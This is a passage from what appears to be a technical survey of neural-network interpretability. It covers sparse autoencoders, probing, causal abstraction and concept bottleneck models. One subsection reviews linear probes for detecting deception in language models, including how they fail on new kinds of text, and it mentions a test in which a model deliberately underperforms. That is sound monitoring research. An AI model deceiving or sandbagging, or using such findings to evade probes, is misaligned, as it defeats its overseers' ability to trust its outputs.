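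Several views of the same event can replace the label, because one view provides the extra information about another. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) proves identifiability results for this case. Another option is to restrict the mixing function. If one sensor responds only to size and another only to brightness, rotating these factors makes each sensor depend on both new coordinates, so the true factors give the sparser description. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses sparsity to identify independent factors without labels. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the theorem places no restrictions on the mixing function.

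Real factors often influence one another, so they are not independent. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the factors and the graph of influences between them. Most of its theorems rely on interventions, which change how a factor arises, for example by fixing the lighting in a room. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys results with different requirements. Some allow general nonlinear mixing but assume that the hidden factors influence one another linearly with normal noise. Others drop that restriction, and some use paired observations from before and after an unknown intervention.

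Recent work has reduced the number of interventions needed. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) identifies d factors and their graph, up to a stated ambiguity, from at least d environments (data sets collected under different conditions). *Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that roughly log d environments can be enough under its modelling assumptions, even if each intervention changes several factors and nobody knows which. It recovers the factors, up to order and scale, along with the graph, the decoder and which factors each intervention changed.

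The number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the number of factors because factors can be told apart by which environments changed them. Ten environments give 1,024 possible yes-or-no patterns, so a thousand factors can each have a different one. The number of environments must grow at least logarithmically even if someone observes all the factors and knows which ones each environment changes, so no method can do fundamentally better.

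### Supervised factors inside a reversible map

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, used extra information to separate factors in the hidden states of existing image networks. They left the original network unchanged and trained a second, reversible network, built from coupling layers, to translate the original network's hidden state into blocks. Each block represents one concept, such as colour, except for a residual block that holds everything else. Because the translation is reversible, a researcher can edit one block, translate back, and run the rest of the original network on the edited state.

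The supervision comes from pairs of images that share a concept. For two images of the same animal species, the training objective makes the species blocks correlated and the other blocks independent. This rules out rotations that mix concepts. Suppose the sizes of paired shapes have a correlation of 0.9 and their brightnesses are unrelated. After a 45-degree rotation, u and v each have a correlation of 0.45 between the two images, so neither isolates what the images share. Within a block, however, the objective depends only on lengths and angles, so rotating the block doesn't change the objective's value, and the method can name only the block as a whole, not its single coordinates.

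Esser and colleagues tested it on coloured handwritten digits, using two networks with 64-dimensional hidden states. They estimated each block's size from how strongly the hidden states of paired images correlated:

| Network | Digit block | Colour block | Residual block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, which rebuilds the image | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Classifier, which names the digit | 22 | 11 | 31 |

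The classifier has a smaller colour block, as expected, since colour doesn't help classify the digit. Randomly varying the colour block hardly changed the classifier's predictions, while varying the digit block changed them a lot. This is good evidence that the blocks affect the output as their names suggest. But about half of each hidden state is in the residual block, which doesn't correspond to a named factor.

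They also trained a version without concept pairs on photographs of faces, then computed a "beard" direction by averaging the difference between faces with and without beards. Moving along this direction added a beard, but also changed the apparent gender in three of the four examples shown, because beards and gender are strongly correlated in the photographs. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) likewise found that supervision helped a reversible network separate groups of sentences.

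### Sparse autoencoders

A language model may represent many thousands of features, and nobody has labelled pairs for most of them. Researchers therefore often use sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, which look for features without labels. An SAE is a separate network that approximates a hidden state x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m + b

The directions d and the offset b are the same for every input, while an encoder computes the strengths a from x. There are usually many more directions than x has dimensions, in order to undo superposition. The standard training objective is to minimize

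squared reconstruction error + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_m|)

where a larger λ makes more of the strengths zero. A popular variant, TopK, instead keeps only the k largest strengths.

Sparsity can rule out a rotation, but it doesn't always favour the true features. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is usually present. Representing the hidden state (1, 0) takes one true direction at strength 1, so the penalty is λ. With directions rotated by 45 degrees, it takes two at strength 0.71, which raises the penalty to 1.41λ, so the sparsity penalty favours the true directions. But if the two features nearly always appear together, the typical state is (1, 1). The penalty is then 2λ with the true directions and 1.41λ with a single diagonal direction, so the SAE learns the combination as one feature.

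### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of each pair and counted two matched features as shared if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). In the small language model Pythia 160M, the SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, they shared 30 percent. Agreement was lower for larger SAEs, higher with longer training, and higher with the standard sparsity penalty than with TopK.

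Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly accurately when the feature was active. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

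Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75 percent chance of reappearing when an SAE was trained with another seed. Most features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The SAEs in this study were smaller and the test compared only decoder vectors, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

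Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues trace much of the instability to a version of the rotation problem. The individual unstable directions change between seeds, but together they span much the same subspace, so each SAE picks different axes for it. However, the subspace's effective dimension is around 60 percent of the hidden state's dimension, so two SAEs agreeing on it is little evidence of what any single feature means.

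### Comparing trained features with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the true features in artificial data, where those features are known. Each artificial hidden state had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, which served as the features. When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other types of SAE recovered almost none, even though they reproduced about two-thirds of the variance in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK SAEs recovered 43 percent and the other types 7 to 9 percent, mostly the common features.

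The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they restricted. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. Another kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A third fixed the encoder's directions at random, which largely determines when each feature is active. The results below are for one type of SAE in the middle of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

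| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Nearly fixed decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions were also almost as accurate for the SAE with a nearly fixed decoder (0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped versions match fully trained SAEs, and that good scores on these tests therefore can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

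Saying that the handicapped SAEs "match" fully trained ones overstates the result, although the scores are close enough to make the tests look weak. The main comparison uses the best handicapped version for each measure, and no single version does well on all of them. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reproduced variance, in 21 of 30 for predicting concepts, and in 20 of 30 for editing.

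The handicapped versions can also learn a good deal. In the two with restricted decoders, the encoder trains freely, so the SAE can still learn when each feature should be active. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so it can still move substantially towards a real feature. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the extra freedom doesn't explain most of the result.

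Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A feature can be useful without being unique. In the shapes example, someone who knows that u increases both size and brightness can use it to make shapes bigger and brighter, even though u is not one of the original factors. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an interpretable feature need not be unique or identifiable. A clear description of u is therefore not evidence that the model computes with u.

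One practical response is to keep only the features that recur across many seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, built a new SAE from the most reproducible ones, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed hidden states nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. This method removes features that depend on a particular seed, but it can't remove errors that come from the training objective. If two features nearly always appear together, SAEs may merge them whatever the seed, and the merged feature will look stable.

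## What probing a network establishes

A sparse autoencoder learns features without labels. Researchers who already know which property they are looking for can instead use labeled examples to train a probe that predicts the property from the network's hidden state. A successful probe shows that the hidden state carries information about the property, but not that the network uses that information.

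### How a probe works

To find out whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, a researcher runs it on sentences whose words linguists have already labelled and saves the hidden state h of each word. The researcher then trains a classifier on the pairs of states and labels, leaving the model's own weights fixed. The simplest probe is linear:

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row per label. Multiplying a row by h and adding the offset b gives that label's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Other probes add one or two hidden layers, which lets them learn nonlinear rules.

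In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for 45 parts of speech. Their linear probe labelled 97.2 percent of words correctly. The probe might have learned the task by itself, or ELMo might hold the information and never use it, though researchers have usually taken such a result to mean that the model "encodes" parts of speech.

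### Why a strong probe finds almost anything

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property and R is the hidden state. H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the hidden state. If four tags are equally likely, H(T) is 2 bits. A hidden state that narrows the choice to two equally likely tags leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information about the tag.

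Processing data can't add information to it. The network computes its hidden states R from the sentence S, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different states, we can also compute the sentence from the states, so I(T; S) can't exceed I(T; R) either, and the two must be equal. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the encoding is lossless, and the later injectivity theorem supports this for most modern language models. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for every lossless network, trained or untrained, so its result would be a fact about language, not the network.

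Consider the parity of a word count. Imagine a model whose hidden state includes n, the number of words in the prompt, and which uses n only to reject prompts that are too long. Nothing the model does depends on whether n is odd. For prompts of one to ten words, a linear probe can only split the numbers at some threshold, which classifies at most six of the ten correctly. A probe with nine ReLU units can compute a zigzag that equals 1 at every odd number and 0 at every even one:

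f(n) = 2 − ReLU(n) + 2 ReLU(n − 2) − 2 ReLU(n − 3) + … − 2 ReLU(n − 9)

This probe is always right, but only because the probe itself works out the parity.

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared the hidden states of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. BERT's states should carry at least as much information as fastText's vectors, since the word can be determined from them. The probe extracted 0.16 bits more about the part of speech from BERT in English, out of a possible 3.61, but 0.13 bits less in Turkish. The true amount cannot be lower for BERT, so the probe must have missed some of the information in its states. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but admit that they have no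 good definition of "easily".

### Measuring the probe's own contribution

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

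| Probe on ELMo | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorize nearly as well as it can label parts of speech, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo organizes words. The nine-unit parity probe has zero selectivity because, with different coefficients, it can fit any labels for the ten numbers.

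Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because the word is easier to identify there.

Pimentel and colleagues object that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't be penalized for it. Another problem appears in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested a probe that works through prompts. The probe reached 74.48 percent on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A hidden state that identifies the word also helps with random tags, so a high score on them isn't due only to the probe. High selectivity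 shows only that the property is easy to read, though low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe's accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures more directly how easily labels can be read from hidden states. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p = 0.9. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe it.

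One way to include it is to add the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The other, the online code, sends the labels in blocks and has both sides retrain the probe after each block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | their hidden states)

With K possible labels, each of the t₁ labels in the first block takes log₂ K bits because there is no trained probe yet. The sum runs over the remaining blocks, and each term uses the probe trained on all earlier blocks. A property that a probe can learn from a few examples therefore has a short code.

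Voita and Titov compared probes for real parts of speech with probes for random tags on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context. A probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the parts of speech (93.7 percent), so accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly. Description length ranked them correctly, because the random tags needed a much longer code (267 kilobits against 163). When training could prune the probe, the hidden layers shrank to 33 and 49 neurons for parts of speech, but only to 214 and 137 for random tags. Across ten probe settings, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight and description length in none.

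Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones, a part-of-speech probe on the first randomized layer lost only about two points of accuracy (from 97.8 to 95.7 percent), but its online code became 53 percent longer. Description length therefore gives "easy to extract" a workable meaning, although it depends on the type of probe and the amount of data. Even when a property is easy to extract, the network may not use it.

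### Information that a network has no use for

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built tasks that a chosen property could not help a network solve. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense gave no clue to the answer.

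A probe for tense was 82.8 percent accurate on one of these networks, for which tense was no help in the task, and 82.9 percent accurate on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would score 50 percent. Most of the tense information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which earlier training on other text had produced. With random starting vectors, the accuracies fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, which are still above chance and nearly equal.

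In an artificial test, the researchers also had a network decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random place in half the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect c far more often than chance, though less well in smaller networks.

These were small recurrent and word-averaging networks, not transformers, but they are enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can find. To tell which properties a particular network does use, researchers have to change its hidden state.

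### Removing a property

Amnesic probing deletes a property from the hidden state and measures how the network's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for the property and then remove the directions it relies on. For one direction w of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). They train a new probe on the edited states, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Any damage to a hidden state can worsen a network's performance, so they compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

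They applied this to BERT's final hidden states, which have 768 dimensions, and then tested how well BERT predicted each word from its edited state. With unedited states, BERT was right about 94 percent of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
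| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The part-of-speech results are the most convincing, because removing random directions did far less damage than removing the part-of-speech directions. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because removing 738 of 768 dimensions ruins the hidden state no matter which directions are removed. A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, but removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and the damage done by removal. Six properties are too few to estimate that correlation well, but phrase boundaries alone are a clear counterexample to the assumption that a network relies on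 whatever a probe can find.

In the test above, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase starts when the word is hidden. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in an earlier layer, before the final state forms.

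The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so information in a nonlinear form may survive. It can also remove properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7 percent for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so they had deleted more than they intended when removing grammatical relations.

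### Matching a network to an algorithm

Removing a property can show that it matters, but not what the network computes with it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general theory for comparing a network with an algorithm. The central technique is to copy part of the hidden state from one input into the network's run on another, then check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Take a task with two pairs of symbols. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has three steps:

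B₁ = (x₁ equals x₂)

B₂ = (x₃ equals x₄)

answer = (B₁ equals B₂)

A network could compute B₁ with two units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are both 0 only when the first two symbols are equal. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The input (1, 0, 1, 1) has an unequal first pair, which sets the two units to 1 and 0. If we copy those values into the run on (0, 0, 1, 0), neither pair appears to match, so according to the algorithm the answer should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

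Trained networks rarely devote separate neurons to each variable. A method called distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation R of the hidden state h, swaps the first k coordinates of Rh, and rotates back. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers found no groups of neurons matching B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on the pairs task, but did find a match after rotating the hidden state. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied the same method to Llama and concluded that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

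Locating an algorithm's variables in a network requires more than matching behaviour under swaps. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, each of those variables must also have its own separate block of the network's variables.

### A map that fits any algorithm

The theory allows the map from hidden state to variables to be any reversible function, not just a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with this much freedom, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has states leading to every possible output, and that the network solves the task and is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

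Like the parity probe, the map computes something that the network need not compute. Since every input has its own hidden state, the map can look up which input produced a state and write the algorithm's variables for that input into separate coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates may hold a combination that no input produces, and the map can translate that combination into any hidden state that makes the network output the algorithm's answer.

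Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using small reversible networks as the nonlinear functions. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. The nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. On the pairs task, the maps reached over 80 percent with a random network.

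The maps worked on new test sentences, but interchange accuracy was low in a further experiment that used entirely different names for training and testing. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading their order.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The most complex nonlinear map fitted almost perfectly throughout, even before training, whereas the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. Because a linear map can fail to match, a successful match is informative. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also contribute part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues say they favour linear maps here but have no formal argument for doing so.

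Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still defend the theory. They argue that a network that matches an algorithm under a complicated map does implement it in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they say the match explains the network's behaviour only if it also predicts what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces using the algorithm above, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that matches found with linear maps help predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

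The test with unseen names supports this reply, because a map that had scored perfectly on familiar names failed it. Testing on new kinds of input is useful whether or not the map is linear. Restricting the map to linear functions is a stronger step, justified only if networks store their variables linearly.

### Whether features are linear

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a linear direction in the hidden state, from a weak version, in which some are. The weak version has good support. Researchers have found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and moving the hidden state along them changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that the strong version is "almost certainly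 false" for transformers, but that many features are approximately linear over a useful range.

The days of the week are the standard counterexample to the strong version, because language models arrange them in a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each following day is about 51 degrees further round, so Sunday is next to Monday. No single direction can represent this order. But the circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can align that plane with two coordinates. So the example rules out one direction per feature, but not the linear maps of distributed alignment search, which can swap several coordinates at once.

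Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map, but they describe one in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so one line could represent the same symbol at several positions.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a harder case, how language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. It found that the best direction for probing the mean turned as the mean changed, so a probe needed at least two dimensions. The mean and spread also interacted, so combining the curve for each did not correctly predict the hidden states when both varied. If this behavior is common, splitting the hidden state into fixed, separate blocks will only be approximately right.

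Some researchers have responded by weakening the hypothesis. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes hidden states as sums of nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which are straight lines. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that people often treat as one: that a network stores features as directions, and that a linear function can read them back. For example, each of the five features arranged in a pentagon is a direction, but a simple linear reading of one also picks up its neighbours. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Evidence for one version doesn't automatically support another. For now, a linear map is a sensible default, but researchers have to check it for each feature.

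### Probes on new kinds of text

Researchers now try to detect deception in language models with probes, so a probe has to work on text unlike its training examples. They usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five deception probes, and three of them scored 1.000 on examples like those in training. On two new datasets combined, the best probe scored 0.722. The best score on one of these datasets, AI Liar, was 0.992, while the best on the other, Roleplaying, was only 0.706.

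A likely reason is that the honest and deceptive examples in the training data and in AI Liar contain identical answers and differ only in the instructions before them. A probe could do well on both by detecting an instruction to deceive. In Roleplaying, the deception is in the answer itself. Model size may also matter, since an earlier probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on Roleplaying.

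A high transfer score can have the same weakness. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to detect lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on others, such as history. The probes transferred perfectly at the best layers, but the lies in every subject followed the same template. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned this template rather than anything specific to deception. Each subject also had only 12 facts.

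Better controls can rule out some of these shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

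Another approach limits what the probe can read. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, worked with principal components, the directions along which a model's hidden states vary most. For each component, they showed a language model the texts that activated it most and least, and asked the language model whether the contrast looked like a general sign of deception. They then trained probes on only the highest-scoring components.

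This closed 78 percent of the gap between an ordinary probe and an oracle on a test about reporting insider trading, but only 25 percent on a test about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Ordinary probes seemed to rely heavily on surface features of their training data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) likewise found that probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better when restricted to a few directions associated with harmful personas.

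## Concept bottlenecks and the part they leave unexplained

A probe can find a concept that the network never uses. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem by making the network predict a set of named concepts first and then compute its answer from them. But the concept values often carry information beyond what their names describe, and designers rarely manage to list every concept a task needs. Many models therefore add a channel for everything else. Steerling-8B, a language model with about 135,000 concepts, is one of them.

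### From an image to concepts to an answer

The standard design comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One network, g, turns the input x into a list of concept values ĉ, and a second network, f, turns that list into the answer ŷ:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues built models for two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other was to pick a bird's species out of 200 from a photograph, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the two networks in three ways:

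- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from the image, and f to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then trains f on g's predictions, mistakes included.
- Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimize the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts.

| Model | X-ray error (grade points) | Bird species error (%) |
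|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck made predictions no worse, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to decide the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 points. The bottleneck models also predicted the birds' attributes more accurately than probing did, getting 3 percent wrong, compared with 9 percent for linear probes on the standard bird network.

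The main attraction is that a person can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image, they can change that one value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were corrected, because its f had learned from true values.

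Corrections can also increase a model's error. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate, because f had learned to rely on values that no longer matched their names.

### Concept values that carry something else

Researchers call this problem concept leakage, and it doesn't require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict two concepts for images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from its two outputs alone whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so both concepts were always false and the second network should have been right half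 the time. It was right 69 percent of the time.

This happened because the concept values were probabilities. Suppose the first network gives a 9 a 0.03 probability of being a 4, because the shapes are similar, and gives an 8 only 0.001. Both values mean "not a 4", but the second network can learn that 0.03 usually goes with an odd digit. Someone inspecting the model would see that "is a 4" strongly affects its answers, but would draw the wrong conclusion about why.

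Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another test, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three hidden quantities were positive, but the model had labelled concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUROC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third quantity through the other two concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model a spare, unlabelled value to hold the missing concept. Across repeated runs, the spare value didn't reliably represent that concept and sometimes held information about the two named concepts instead.

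*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage arises when the concepts don't fully determine the answer, which is usually the case outside toy problems. A model can then improve its answers by using other information from the input.

Rounding each concept to yes or no before passing it on does not completely fix leakage, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes to the use of unrounded probabilities. A long enough list of yes-or-no answers can describe an image quite well even if the questions are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with concepts defined by random cuts through the space of images.

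### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the probabilities ĉ carry about the answer y beyond what the yes-or-no concepts c carry:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the digit example, c never varies, so it leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about odd or even. A prediction that is right 69 percent of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits, so the leakage is at least 0.11 bits.

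*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that don't require estimating information. The first trains a model on shuffled concept labels, which contain no information about the image, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing. The second takes a model trained on the true labels and replaces its predicted concepts with the correct ones, which should improve its final predictions or at least not make them worse.

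The label-free bottleneck, a popular type, failed both tests. It was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with real ones, and its accuracy fell sharply when it received the correct concepts. A bottleneck with rounded concepts passed both tests, as did the paper's own design, which also models how concepts depend on one another. Another design leaked slightly, reaching 5 percent accuracy on shuffled labels, where guessing would give 1 percent.

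### Channels around the bottleneck

Rounding reduces leakage but usually lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues responded in 2022 by adding a side channel, a second path from the input to the answer that skips the concepts. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the side channel recovers accuracy but sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to correct concepts.

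Koh and colleagues had already seen that a side channel makes a model's concepts harder to correct. Suppose a model wrongly decides that a bird has black wings, and a birdwatcher changes the concept to "red". The side channel still carries the original image and may still pass on "black wings" in some form. The correction reaches only part of the computation, and nobody can say how large that part is.

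Language models need an unlabelled path beside the concept layer more than image classifiers do, because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. Gao and colleagues describe CB-LLM as having both. It uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the unlabelled path. One network is trained to recover the concepts from that path, while the model is trained to prevent this.

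Backpack language models avoid named concepts. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed sense vectors, which the model learns without labels. "Bank" might have one vector that promotes words about money and another that promotes words about rivers. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words in the context:

output vector = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Because a sense vector is the same in every sentence, a researcher can inspect or edit it once, and any edit applies wherever the word appears. But the weights α, which are never negative, depend on the whole context. The sum shows that the river sense of "bank" got a weight of 0.8, but not how the model computed that weight.

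### Three parts of a hidden state

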